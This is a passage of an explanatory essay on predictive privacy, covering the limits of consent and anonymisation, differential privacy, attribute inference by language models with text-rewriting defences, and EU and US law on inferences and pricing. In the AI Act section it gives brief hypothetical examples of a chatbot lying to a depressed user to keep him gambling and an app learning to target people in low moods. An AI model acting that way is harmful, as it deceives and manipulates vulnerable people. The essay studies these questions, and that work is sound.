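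The case for fraud detection is stronger, at least in banking. Suppose a bank's software blocks 1,000 card payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its precision is only 10%, but the 900 honest customers can confirm their payments by answering a text message, and the other 100 keep their money. The bank also soon learns which alerts were wrong and can use that information to improve the model.

The same precision can do serious harm when a flag leads directly to a penalty. From October 2013 the US state of Michigan used a computer system to look for unemployment fraud, and for almost two years the system could accuse people without any human review. It mostly applied fixed rules to mismatches between claimants' and employers' records, so its results don't show how accurate trained models are at detecting fraud. When the state later re-examined 22,427 of the automated decisions, it found that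 93% were wrong. That is close to the error rate of the imaginary bank, but some people in Michigan learned they had been accused only when the state seized their tax refunds.

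## What consent, anonymisation and technical safeguards protect

People who do not want to be profiled can refuse to share their data, or share it only without their name. Both measures apply only to a person's own records, so a predictive model trained on other people's records can still produce an estimate about someone who contributed no data.

### Why one refusal changes little

*Predictive Privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2022) uses Facebook to illustrate the problem. If only a few per cent of its more than two billion users state their sexual orientation, the company can still train a model on the Likes and stated orientation of millions of people. It can then use that model to estimate the orientation of everyone else, including users who deliberately left the field blank.

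Withdrawing from a large training set makes almost no difference to how well the model predicts. In the Dutch contest to predict births, adding people beyond about 100,000 improved the results only marginally, so a model trained on five million people would probably work about as well with four million. Cofone (2026), in *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, points out that erasing everything about one person also doesn't remove the ability to make predictions about her, because that ability comes from patterns in many people's data.

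Withholding the input protects people better, because a model that works from Likes can infer little about someone who has none. But other people may supply the input, as in the studies that inferred a person's sexual orientation from their friends. Cofone gives the example of a stalker who uses signals from a victim's devices and other people's posts to work out where she probably lives. Cofone sees this as a reason to place duties on the companies that make such inferences, since no individual can keep track of them all.

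Anonymising the training data doesn't help the man who refused either. It is meant to prevent re-identification, as when Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's hospital records in a dataset without names in the 1990s. An analyst can train a model on nameless records and needs to know who someone is only when applying the model to them. Good anonymisation therefore protects the volunteers, but not the people the company later makes predictions about.

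### Control, context and prediction

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier imagined a depression detector trained on psychiatric patients' recordings. An employer could run it on a job interview with an applicant, Maya, who agreed to the recording and did not mention her health. Three accounts of privacy give different reasons for objecting to this.

On the first account, protecting privacy means letting people control who has which information about them. Maya can complain if the employer used the recording for something she had not agreed to. But if she ticked a box allowing "automated analysis", she has little to object to on this account. The patients also agreed to donate their recordings, and Maya never had a diagnosis to withhold.

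Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, the standard is instead whether information flows according to the norms of the setting. A doctor may discuss a patient's depression with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. Employers may judge how an applicant answers questions, but most people would not expect them to test her for depression, so the test can be wrong under this theory even if Maya ticked the box. But nobody passed on a diagnosis. Maya gave the employer a recording, as the norms allow, and the software derived the health information from it. Mühlhoff considers the theory unsuitable for predictions. A defender could answer that the software's report to the employer is itself a flow of health information that breaks the norms. This answer works for job interviews, but less well where norms are unsettled, such as those on what a music service may infer from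 someone's playlists.

Mühlhoff's own concept, predictive privacy, applies to the prediction itself. Someone violates it by using many other people's data to predict sensitive information about a person or group, without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. This covers Maya's case even if all the patients consented, and even if the model wrongly predicts that she is depressed. Greater accuracy would not make the practice acceptable.

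The phrase "against their will" is the weak point. If every employer in her field demands the test, Maya may agree because she needs a job. Mühlhoff responds that predictive privacy is a collective good. He argues that people should not be entirely free to decide what they disclose to data companies, because their disclosures affect others, and that affected groups should be able to exercise data rights together. Limiting what people disclose could mean a serious loss of freedom. A man who states on Facebook that he is gay also provides a training label, but restricting the company's use of that label is easier to justify than stopping him from saying so, which would restrict his freedom because of what the company might do.

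### Solove's argument about consent and sensitive data

In 2024 Solove and Hartzog, in *Kafka in the Age of AI*, had already argued that privacy laws rely too heavily on individual control. Solove argued in October 2026 that inference makes the problem much worse. The argument has four premises:

1. Privacy laws mostly rely on notices that tell people what data a company collects, so that they can decide whether to agree.
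2. What a company infers goes beyond what the notice disclosed.
3. Many laws protect sensitive data, such as health data, more strictly than ordinary data.
4. Companies can infer sensitive data from ordinary data.

Solove concludes that consent is a "farce" and that deciding which data to classify as sensitive is nearly impossible.

The premise about notices is broadly right about current laws, but legislators can also restrict what companies do with data regardless of consent, as Cofone recommends.

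A notice can name the inference, which is the best reply to the second premise. Target set out to find pregnant customers, so it could have told customers it was doing this. They could judge "We will estimate whether you are pregnant" much more easily than a list of recorded purchases. Colorado's privacy law already requires explicit consent for keeping some sensitive inferences, according to *Privacy by proxy*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. However, according to the same article, a company can't notify someone whose data it never collected directly and whose identity it doesn't know.

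Naming the inference in a privacy notice also fails if the company decides what to infer only after collecting the data. *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (Solow-Niederman, 2022) adds that people can't anticipate which data need protecting, because seemingly irrelevant details can turn out to be informative. Most people don't read privacy notices anyway, as Solove notes, and better wording is unlikely to change that.

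Laws do single out sensitive data, because some records are more dangerous than others in the wrong hands. A clinic's record of a pregnancy is more dangerous than a receipt for lotion, even if both contain some information about whether a person is pregnant. The law can treat them differently without assuming that the receipt is harmless.

The fourth premise makes inference sound more reliable than it often is. Holder (2020), in *The Legal Status of Inferences*, points out that no organisation can be completely certain of an inference and that some inferences are wrong. But wrong inferences can also do harm. Cofone gives the example of a system that makes a false inference about a woman's abortion history, which an abuser could still use against her.

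A better reply is to attach the stricter protection to the inference instead of the data. A record of buying lotion would then get that protection only when someone used it to estimate whether a woman was pregnant. Regulators would not have to classify every purchase in advance, but they would need to know how companies use data internally, which is harder to check than what they collect. The rule would also have to distinguish a marketer from a medical researcher who runs the same regression. *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences*, Ohm's (2021) review of Solow-Niederman's article, describes preventing harmful inference while permitting science as challenging. Solove's argument is therefore strong against consent to data collection and fixed lists of sensitive data, but weaker against rules that apply to inferences.

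### What differential privacy guarantees

Technical safeguards can protect the people in a dataset much better than removing their names. Publishing only totals isn't enough either. Dwork and Roth (2014) show this in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* with two counts from a medical database, the number of people with the sickle cell trait and the number of people with the trait who are not named X. Subtracting the second count from the first reveals whether X has the trait.

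Differential privacy prevents this by adding enough randomness that no result depends much on any one person. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) gives the definition:

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

Here K is the randomised procedure that produces the results, D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one person's record, and S is any set of possible results. The formula limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection but less accurate results.

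An old survey technique called randomised response is an example of this. Suppose researchers ask people whether they have had cancer. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People who have had cancer then answer "yes" with probability 3/4, and the others with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1.

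The researchers can still learn about the population, because:

share answering "yes" = 1/4 + 1/2 × share who have had cancer

If 35% of smokers and 26% of non-smokers answer "yes", the researchers can work out that about 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have had cancer (these numbers are invented). With 10,000 smokers in the survey, the typical error in the 20% would be only about one percentage point. But a "yes" from one smoker raises the probability that she has had cancer only from 20% to 43%, and she can always say the coin determined her answer. The protection weakens if she answers again with new coin tosses, because the ratio could then reach 3 × 3 = 9.

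In an example of Dwork's, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of a smoker named Mary rise. They would have risen whether or not she took part, so differential privacy does not count the increase as a harm from participating. The finding may also help her by persuading her to stop smoking. The obvious alternative is to compare what an outsider knows about a person before and after the data is released. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains the problem with this test, which would count the discovery that smoking causes cancer as a privacy violation.

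Developers can train a model with differential privacy by limiting how much each person's record can change the weights and adding random noise. If Kosinski and colleagues had done this, an attacker could have learned little from the model about any one volunteer's Likes. But the model would still have linked liking Britney Spears's page with being gay, and anyone could have applied it to other men. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, describes differential privacy as quantifying the risk to individuals "when their information appears in a dataset".

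A dispute over the 2020 US census shows how little differential privacy does to prevent inference. Kenny and colleagues predicted the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses, about as accurately with differentially private census data as with the 2010 data. They took this as a sign that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that the system had worked as intended, because it hid individual answers while preserving the statistical link between names, places and race. They called the result "science" and compared it to learning that a smoker has a higher risk of cancer.

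Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, object that differential privacy assumes that learning about one person from other people's records is not a privacy violation. Such an inference, when accurate, can still disclose something private.

Making a discovery is different from applying it to someone. The finding that smokers are more likely to get cancer is not about any particular person, so it is not a violation under Mühlhoff's definition. An insurer that uses it to predict Mary's health and raise her premiums treats her differently, so the definition would apply if she objected or did not know. Bun and colleagues would still deny that anyone had violated her privacy. Even if they are right, she may have good reason to object to the higher premium, and differential privacy cannot protect her from it.

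### Removing a trait from a model

Some researchers have tried to stop models from learning sensitive traits. A neural network summarises its input as lists of numbers, called representations, which it uses to calculate its answer. Representations play a similar role to the 100 components in the Likes study, and can contain information about traits that the model was not trained to predict.

Congzheng Song and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell University used the term "overlearning" in a 2020 paper to describe a model learning to recognise attributes that are not part of its training task. For example, they found that a model trained only to tell men from women in photographs had also learned to recognise race and individual identity. Early layers of a network tend to pick out general features, such as shapes and textures in a face, because these help with the task it was trained for. The same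 features are useful for many other tasks, so someone with a few labelled examples can repurpose the model.

A common remedy is to train the model against an opponent that tries to guess the trait from its representations. The model's training then minimises:

error on the main task − λ × opponent's error in guessing the trait

The number λ (lambda) sets how much performance on the main task the developer will give up to hide the trait. In 2018 Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg tested this approach on tweets. Even when the opposing classifier did no better than chance, a new classifier trained afterwards on the same representations could often still detect traits such as the writer's race, gender or age, because the representations still contained that information.

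Other methods offer a narrow mathematical guarantee. LEACE, published in 2023 by Nora Belrose and colleagues, makes the average representation the same for people with and without the trait, so that no linear classifier, which adds up weighted numbers, can detect it. A nonlinear classifier may still detect the trait. Suppose each representation is a pair of numbers, either (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for people with the trait and either (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for everyone else, with both pairs equally common in each group. Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear classifier fails, but multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for people with the trait and −1 for everyone else.

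Song and Shmatikov concluded that for some tasks overlearning is unavoidable, even when the trait is censored. Removing the trait perfectly would still protect people only from those who see the representations but not the original data. It could protect users of a phone app that sends representations to a server and keeps their photographs on the phone, but it would not stop a shop that still has its customers' receipts from training another model.

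### Hiding clues in text

People can also change what they write before a language model reads it. In 2023, Staab and colleagues tested a commercial anonymisation tool from Microsoft, which replaced the names, places, ages, dates, organisations and sums of money it detected in Reddit comments with asterisks. Such a tool can miss indirect clues, such as a mention of a "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. After anonymisation, GPT-4 still guessed users' locations correctly about 55% of the time, down from about 86%. Across the traits tested, its accuracy fell from 85% to 44% in the easiest cases, where users had mostly stated the trait directly, but only from 78% to 64% in moderately hard ones.

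Newer methods use language models for the defence as well. In a method that Staab and colleagues published in 2025, one model guesses the writer's traits, another rewrites the text to remove the clues behind the guess, and the process repeats. Two later papers try to improve on this adversarial rewriting. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first works out what the writer is trying to say, then keeps the details that matter for it. If someone asks for career advice, the rewrite might keep their job but remove clues about their city. TRACE, a method from *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), identifies the words that contribute most to a guess and rewrites those.

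| Test | Method | Correct guesses before | Correct guesses after | Usefulness of the text (1 = unchanged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, Reddit-style texts | Microsoft tool | 65% | 41% | 0.83 |
| | Adversarial rewriting | 65% | 37% | 0.79 |
| | Their own method | 65% | 35% | 0.92 |
| Shen and colleagues, SynthPAI (synthetic comments) | Microsoft tool | 61% | 50% | 0.81 |
| | Adversarial rewriting | 61% | 33% | 0.72 |
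| | Their own method | 61% | 41% | 0.92 |
| Yan and colleagues, synthetic comments | Adversarial rewriting | 71% | 39% | 0.88 |
| | TRACE | 71% | 28% | 0.87 |

The two papers measured usefulness differently, so usefulness scores can be compared only within each paper. Both relied partly on automatic ratings of readability, preserved meaning and invented content. Shen and colleagues also measured how much of the original wording remained.

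Which method is best depends on how much usefulness a person would give up for privacy. The overall scores that Shen and colleagues report match this formula:

overall score = usefulness − (correct guesses after ÷ correct guesses before)

On SynthPAI, the paper's method scores 0.25 and adversarial rewriting scores 0.17, although adversarial rewriting hides more personal information. The formula gives hiding information the same weight as its other term. Adversarial rewriting would score higher if hiding information had more than about 1.6 times the weight of the other term.

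TRACE's advantage also depends on which model does the rewriting. When Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o, guesses on the synthetic comments were 27% accurate with TRACE and 26% accurate with adversarial rewriting. On SynthPAI, TRACE still protected better, with guesses 34% accurate compared with 42% for adversarial rewriting.

Some traits are much harder to hide than others. On the Reddit-style texts, Shen and colleagues' method reduced correct guesses about location from 59% to 10%, but correct guesses about gender only from 89% to 73%. Accuracy for income did not fall at all. These differences arise partly because random guesses are right about half the time when a trait has only two options.

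Yan and colleagues also tried adding text that causes a model to refuse to guess. Combined with TRACE, this reduced accuracy to below 5% on several openly available models. But finding suitable text requires access to a model's internal probabilities, and an attacker could delete the added text or switch to another model. If the attacker guessed at random whenever the model refused, about 13% to 16% of the guesses would still be right.

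Developers can train models to refuse requests to profile people, but in 2023 models rarely refused. Staab and colleagues found refusal rates of 0% for Meta's Llama 2, 2.8% for Anthropic's Claude and 10.7% for Google's PaLM 2. Many of PaLM 2's refusals concerned comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safety filter. Some later models refuse more often, but someone who wants to profile others can choose a model that does not.

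All these tests also measure protection only against the models available when they were run. Rewriting a comment does not change copies that other people have already made, and an attacker can keep a copy and try again with a better model.

### How well people judge what they reveal

People deciding what to share or rewrite need some idea of what others could infer from it. *Beyond PII* describes a survey of 240 Americans, who each read four short synthetic texts and rated how likely a language model was to infer each of eight traits. Each text revealed one of the traits, which participants identified 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They were best at recognising clues to location (67%) and worst at recognising clues to occupation (21%). Eight percent of participants identified the trait in all four texts, and 14% missed it every time. Participants who used chatbots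 more frequently did no better.

The researchers then told participants which trait the model could infer and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it. Their rewrites worked in 28% of cases. Given the same information, ChatGPT succeeded in 50%, and a specialised tool for removing personal details succeeded in at most 24% of the texts where it found any. If noticing a clue and removing it are unrelated skills, a participant working alone would do both about 13% of the time.

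Participants often reworded a text but left the clue in place. One text mentioned the ghost of an executed monarch in Munich's Residenz palace. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace", which didn't hide the city. One participant succeeded by writing about a "local ghost story spot" and replacing the monarch with a man. In a sample of rewrites examined closely, paraphrasing worked 37% of the time, replacing details with more general ones 67% and adding ambiguity 71%. The researchers chose similar numbers of successes and failures for this sample, so the rates are useful for comparing strategies but don't show how often each would succeed in general.

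The participants were rewriting invented texts about strangers, and might have been more careful with their own secrets. But the researchers also told them which trait to hide, an advantage people normally lack. Having a chatbot rewrite their text would help some people, but they would have to show the original to the company that runs it.

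## Legal limits on data, inferences, models and uses

A law can stop a company from making predictions about people who gave it no data, which anonymising data or rewriting text cannot do. Legislators can intervene at four points, illustrated by Maya's case. Her prospective employer ran her interview recording through a depression detector trained on psychiatric patients. A law could restrict what researchers do with the patients' recordings, what anyone may infer from a voice, who may obtain the trained model, or which tests employers may use.

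Restricting an early stage, such as training, blocks more harmful uses but also more useful ones. A ban on training a model on the recordings would stop employers from misusing it, but would also stop doctors from using it. A ban on testing job applicants with the model would still let doctors use it, but such a ban works only if somebody finds out what employers are doing.

### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

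The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to information about identifiable people. Under its principle of purpose limitation, a company must specify a purpose when it collects data and may not later use the data for an incompatible one. Under data minimisation, it may process only what it needs for that purpose.

In October 2024, in a case brought by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems against Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that under the principle of data minimisation, a social network may not use all the personal data it has gathered for targeted adverts, regardless of the data's age and type. This reduces the data available for personalising adverts, and so for manipulating people with them. But Meta can still target adverts with some of its data, and the Court did not set a maximum age for the data.

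Purpose limitation mainly protects against secondary use. A company that wants to reuse data has to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the original one, how sensitive the data is and how the reuse could affect people. A shop could probably use its sales records to forecast how many nappies each branch needs, but would find it much harder to justify scoring every customer on how likely they are to be pregnant. Funta and Kohlenz point out in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that companies rarely collect purchase histories or loyalty-card data to train models, but often want to reuse them for prediction.

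Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the purpose limitation principle "rather toothless" in practice. Companies judge for themselves whether two purposes are compatible, and can skip this test if people consent. The principle also stops applying once the data is anonymous. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier give the example of UK Biobank, a medical research database that shared anonymised data with insurers.

### Limits on data brokers

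In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against data brokers for unfair or deceptive practices. Its January 2024 settlement with the location broker X-Mode prohibits the company from selling data on visits to sensitive places such as medical clinics, places of worship and domestic-violence shelters. The settlement makes surveillance harder, but it binds only X-Mode.

Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, Oregon has prohibited companies from selling data that locates a person to within 1,750 feet (about 530 metres). The ban applies to sales to any buyer, so it avoids the dispute over whether government agencies may buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. But an app can still use the locations it collects to personalise its own service or time its offers. The ban may also not cover inferences from the locations, such as that a phone's owner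 goes to church.

California residents can use a single state website to ask every registered data broker to delete their data. This removes much of the work that makes individual requests impractical. Brokers have had to act on these requests since August 2026, and must check for new ones at least every 45 days. The requests do not cover data that people give directly to companies they deal with, so Target could keep its own records and continue calculating pregnancy scores.

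### When an inference counts as sensitive data

The GDPR prohibits the use of data revealing traits such as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless the person gives explicit consent or another exception applies. Solove objects to lists of sensitive traits because companies can infer these traits from ordinary data. European courts have responded to this problem by treating some ordinary data as sensitive.

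In August 2022 the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his partner's name, which the authorities would then publish online. The Court held that the name was sensitive data because readers could deduce his sexual orientation from it. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that a record of visits to certain websites or apps can also be sensitive, whether or not the information it reveals is correct.

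Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU, used this approach against an advertising company. The European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* summarises the decision of 2 October 2026. Xandr, now part of Microsoft, ran automatic auctions for advertising space in Grindr, a dating app aimed at gay, bi, trans and queer people. It processed at least the fact that a person was using Grindr, their phone's advertising ID and their IP address. The Norwegian authority treated this as data about sexual orientation. It found that the consent Grindr had collected, on which Xandr relied, was invalid, and held that each company must check for itself that consent is valid.

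The decision restricts a form of personalised advertising, and it could also limit surveillance, because an advertising ID is often enough to trace someone. Using Grindr is strong evidence of a person's orientation and liking Britney Spears's page is weak evidence, but none of these decisions specifies how strong the evidence must be for the stricter rules to apply. If any change in probability were enough, a receipt for lotion would be health data, but if the law required near certainty, a company could combine 100 weak clues without the stricter rules applying to any of them.

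### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by a computer that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. They usually have to let the person contest the decision and ask for a human review.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice applied this right to credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the woman might have had no one to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA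 would not have made a decision and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025, the Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of which personal data the check had used and how, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

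These rulings protect people whom lenders, landlords or employers sort by score. They do much less to limit personalisation and manipulation, because seeing one advert rather than another rarely affects a person as seriously as losing a loan. They also allow a bank employee to consider the score alongside other evidence, but it may be hard to tell whether the employee is exercising judgement or just approving the computer's recommendation.

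### Seeing and challenging an inference

California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile of someone. In 2022 the state's attorney general confirmed that when people ask to see their data, a business must also give them the inferences it generated itself. A customer could find out that a shop has labelled her as pregnant, but the shop doesn't have to reveal trade secrets about how it reached that conclusion. Her right to deletion covers only the data the shop collected from her, which arguably excludes its inferences.

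The laws in Oregon and Minnesota that revealed Acxiom's customers have a similar weakness. When someone in Oregon asks who bought their data, a company can choose to list the buyers of anyone's data instead. Minnesota allows this if the company doesn't keep separate records for each person. A buyer on such a list may therefore not have bought the data of the person who asked.

Disclosure can give people the evidence they need to complain about personalisation, manipulation or surveillance, but it does not stop these practices. Minnesota's law goes further for serious decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs, by letting people ask why profiling led to a particular result and what they could have done to get a different one. If the data was wrong, they can have it corrected and the decision reconsidered.

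In 2019 Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford proposed a broader "right to reasonable inferences". It would apply to inferences that invade privacy or could damage someone's reputation, are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before making such an inference, a company would have to show that:

- the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
- the inference is relevant to the decision and acceptable for that purpose;
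- the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person affected could then challenge the inference. Maya's employer would have to justify using her voice as evidence, explain why depression matters for the job and show that the detector works on job applicants.

The last of these requirements would be demanding even for a fairly good model. Suppose that 5% of applicants are depressed, and that the detector flags 70% of them and 10% of everyone else. Then:

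precision = (0.70 × 0.05) ÷ (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 27%

Nearly three in four of the applicants the test flagged would not be depressed. A developer could still advertise a high AUC, so a regulator would need to ask for the test's precision among the people the employer will screen.

The other two requirements depend on a moral judgement about which inferences are acceptable, and Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal leaves much of that judgement to regulators and courts. This creates real uncertainty for companies, but it also allows the right to cover accurate inferences. For example, it could be unreasonable to screen applicants for an accounting job for depression, even with a perfectly accurate test. The proposal is not EU law, but the credit-scoring rulings and Minnesota's right to question a result provide parts of it.

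### Whether a model can be personal data

Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that remember*, identify a gap in the GDPR's coverage of machine learning. The regulation covers the personal data used to train a model and the later use of the model on a person. Between those two stages, people have no data protection rights over the model itself, and its owner can sell it or rent it out.

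The gap would close if the model itself counted as personal data. Veale and colleagues argue that some models should, because an attacker can recover information about the people in the training set. In a model inversion attack, someone who already has some facts about those people uses the model to estimate more. Researchers have used such attacks to infer patients' genetic markers from a model that recommended doses of a blood thinner. They have also reconstructed faces from a face-recognition system well enough for people to pick the right person from a line-up 95% of the time. A membership inference attack reveals only whether someone was in the training set, but that can be sensitive, for example if everyone in the set has dementia.

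Their legal argument is that such a model resembles a pseudonymised dataset, in which codes replace names. Under the GDPR, this is still personal data because someone with the key to the codes can identify the people in it. If a company can use one dataset to extract personal details from a model, that dataset works like the key. The Court of Justice has also held that data can be personal even if another organisation has the information needed to identify someone.

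In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, took a similar position. It advised that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant, which authorities have to judge case by case.

If a model is personal data, the people in its training set may be able to find out what it contains about them, object to its use or have their data erased. These rights would do little for Maya, because her data was never in the model. Better privacy technology could even weaken legal control. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that training with differential privacy can make a model anonymous, and its owner may then pass it on without following the GDPR.

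### Deleting models and restricting their reuse

In the United States, the FTC can order a company to delete models it built with unlawfully obtained data, without deciding whether the models themselves are personal data. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos. According to the FTC, Everalbum had used some users' photos to develop face-recognition technology, and had misled users about its use of face recognition and about deleting their photos when they closed their accounts. A 2022 settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, included a similar requirement.

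Forcing a company to delete a model takes away what it gained by breaking the rules, which a small fine may not. Deletion also prevents every later use of that model, whether for personalisation, manipulation or surveillance. But this remedy applies only if the company broke the rules when it obtained or used the data. If psychiatric patients properly consent to research and the hospital later sells a model trained on their data, there may be no violation that would justify deleting it.

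Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose extending purpose limitation to models. No one could train, use or transfer a model for purposes other than those for which its training data was collected. The restriction would apply even if the data had been anonymised, so a hospital could share its depression detector with another hospital but not with an insurer or an employer.

They would enforce the restriction in stages. Before training a model, a developer would have to trace the original purpose of the data and assess how others might misuse the model. If the assessment found a high-risk secondary use, the developer would have to register the model in a public database. The developer would also need a regulator's permission to let anyone download the model. The regulator could instead require "hosted access", in which outsiders send queries to the model but cannot copy it.

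Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's main criticism of the EU's AI Act, written before the final text was available, is that it regulates particular uses of a model but not its transfer from one use to another. The final Act partly addresses this by placing the original provider's legal duties on anyone who repurposes an AI system for a high-risk use, such as recruitment. An employer that adapted a medical depression detector to screen applicants would probably have to test it, document how it works and arrange human oversight. The Act would allow the reuse once the employer met these requirements, whereas Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would prohibit it.

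The proposal works best for models with a narrow purpose. An LLM learns from text that people wrote for many different reasons, so a strict reading would make it almost impossible to train one. If "general assistance" counted as a purpose, the rule would allow nearly anything, including guessing whether the author of a cover letter is depressed. The proposal would also block some beneficial reuse. For example, it could stop a charity from using a hospital's model of missed appointments to offer patients lifts. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that patients will be more willing to volunteer data if they know insurers will not benefit from it. This is plausible, but they do not test it.

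### Uses that the EU prohibits

The AI Act bans some uses regardless of how a company obtained the data or model. The bans in the table have applied since February 2025. The examples are illustrations, not court decisions.

| Ban | What it covers | Probably banned | Probably not banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | A chatbot that lies to a depressed user so that he keeps gambling | An advert written to suit the reader's personality |
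| Exploiting vulnerability | Use of someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, with similar harm | Pushing ruinous loans at people who are desperate for money | Offering a discount to people on low incomes |
| Social scoring | Ratings of people's behaviour or traits that lead to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | A housing office that rejects people because of their online friendships | A lender's score based on repayment history |
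| Crime prediction | Estimates of a person's risk of offending based solely on profiling or personality | Flagging a man as a likely burglar because of his age and neighbourhood | Helping detectives assess evidence that links a suspect to a burglary |
| Biometric categorisation | Use of a person's face, voice or other biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Inferring that a man is gay from his photograph | Inferring the same thing from his Facebook Likes |

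The last row shows how narrow some of the bans are. Police persecuting a group would get much the same list of names from either model, but only one model uses biometric data. Health is also missing from the ban's list of traits, so the ban would not stop the depression test. A separate ban on inferring emotions at work might not apply either, because depression is an illness rather than an emotion.

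The ban on manipulation covers systems that have the effect of distorting people's behaviour, even if nobody intended it. A gambling app that learned by itself to send free bets to people in low moods could therefore violate it. But a regulator would have to show that the offer led someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and outsiders can rarely prove this without the company's own experiments.

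The harm must also be significant, but the Act does not define significance in money or any other unit. If free bets cost 100,000 customers €20 each, the company has taken €2 million, but perhaps nobody has suffered a significant loss. The Act mentions harm to groups, and its preamble says that harm can accumulate over time, so a court might add the losses together. Until a court rules on this, companies will not know where the limit is. A precise limit, however, would let companies design their offers to stay just below it.

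The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from using sensitive data to target adverts at people through profiling, even with their consent. It also prohibits all adverts based on profiling if the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Neither rule requires proof of harm, so regulators can enforce them more easily.

Many forms of emotional targeting remain legal if companies disclose them. An article in the Chinese news outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), gives the example of a shop whose cameras analyse customers' expressions to choose adverts. Since August 2026, such a shop has had to display a notice.

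Intelligence agencies are largely outside these rules. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the GDPR also excludes national security. An intelligence agency could therefore use a system to infer people's religion from their faces, unless national law or human rights law prevented it. However, the Court of Justice held in 2020 that EU privacy law still applies when a government orders telecoms companies to hand over their customers' data for national security. The police have no general exemption from the AI Act.

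### Rules on personalised prices

Since 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell consumers if they used automated decision-making to personalise a price. Sellers do not have to reveal what data they used or what others pay, so a customer who is told that her price is personalised may still not know whether it is higher than other people's.

Several American states and cities have chosen bans instead. New Jersey's governor signed one in July 2026. It stops grocers from setting prices with personal data collected online or through cameras, sensors and biometric monitoring in shops, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports that the state also imposed a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels. The New York City Council approved a broader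 measure that covers both goods and services, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk* reports that New York's state legislature has also sent the governor a bill banning individualised prices for certain products and services.

These laws ban one use of personal data but leave the profile intact. A grocer barred from using a shopper's browsing history to set her price could still use it to choose which products to show her. *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports a similar Californian bill but treats personalised prices as one result of a larger problem, the harvesting of personal data.

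Discounts also make personal pricing hard to regulate. In the earlier example of ten customers, a shop made the most money by charging three of them $20 and the other seven $12. It could get the same result by charging everyone $20 and sending the seven an $8 coupon. A law that exempts personal coupons can therefore leave personal pricing largely untouched, while one that bans them also takes cheap offers away from people who could not afford the full price. Dubé and Misra estimate that more than 60% of ZipRecruiter's customers would pay less under personal pricing, which suggests that a ban can leave many customers worse off even if customers as a whole gain.

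### Proposals to change the EU's rules

The EU is revising the GDPR and the AI Act to reduce the cost of compliance, through a package called the Digital Omnibus that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the package's supporters expect it to save €5 billion by 2029, or about €11 per person in the EU. This figure covers much more than the rules on inference.

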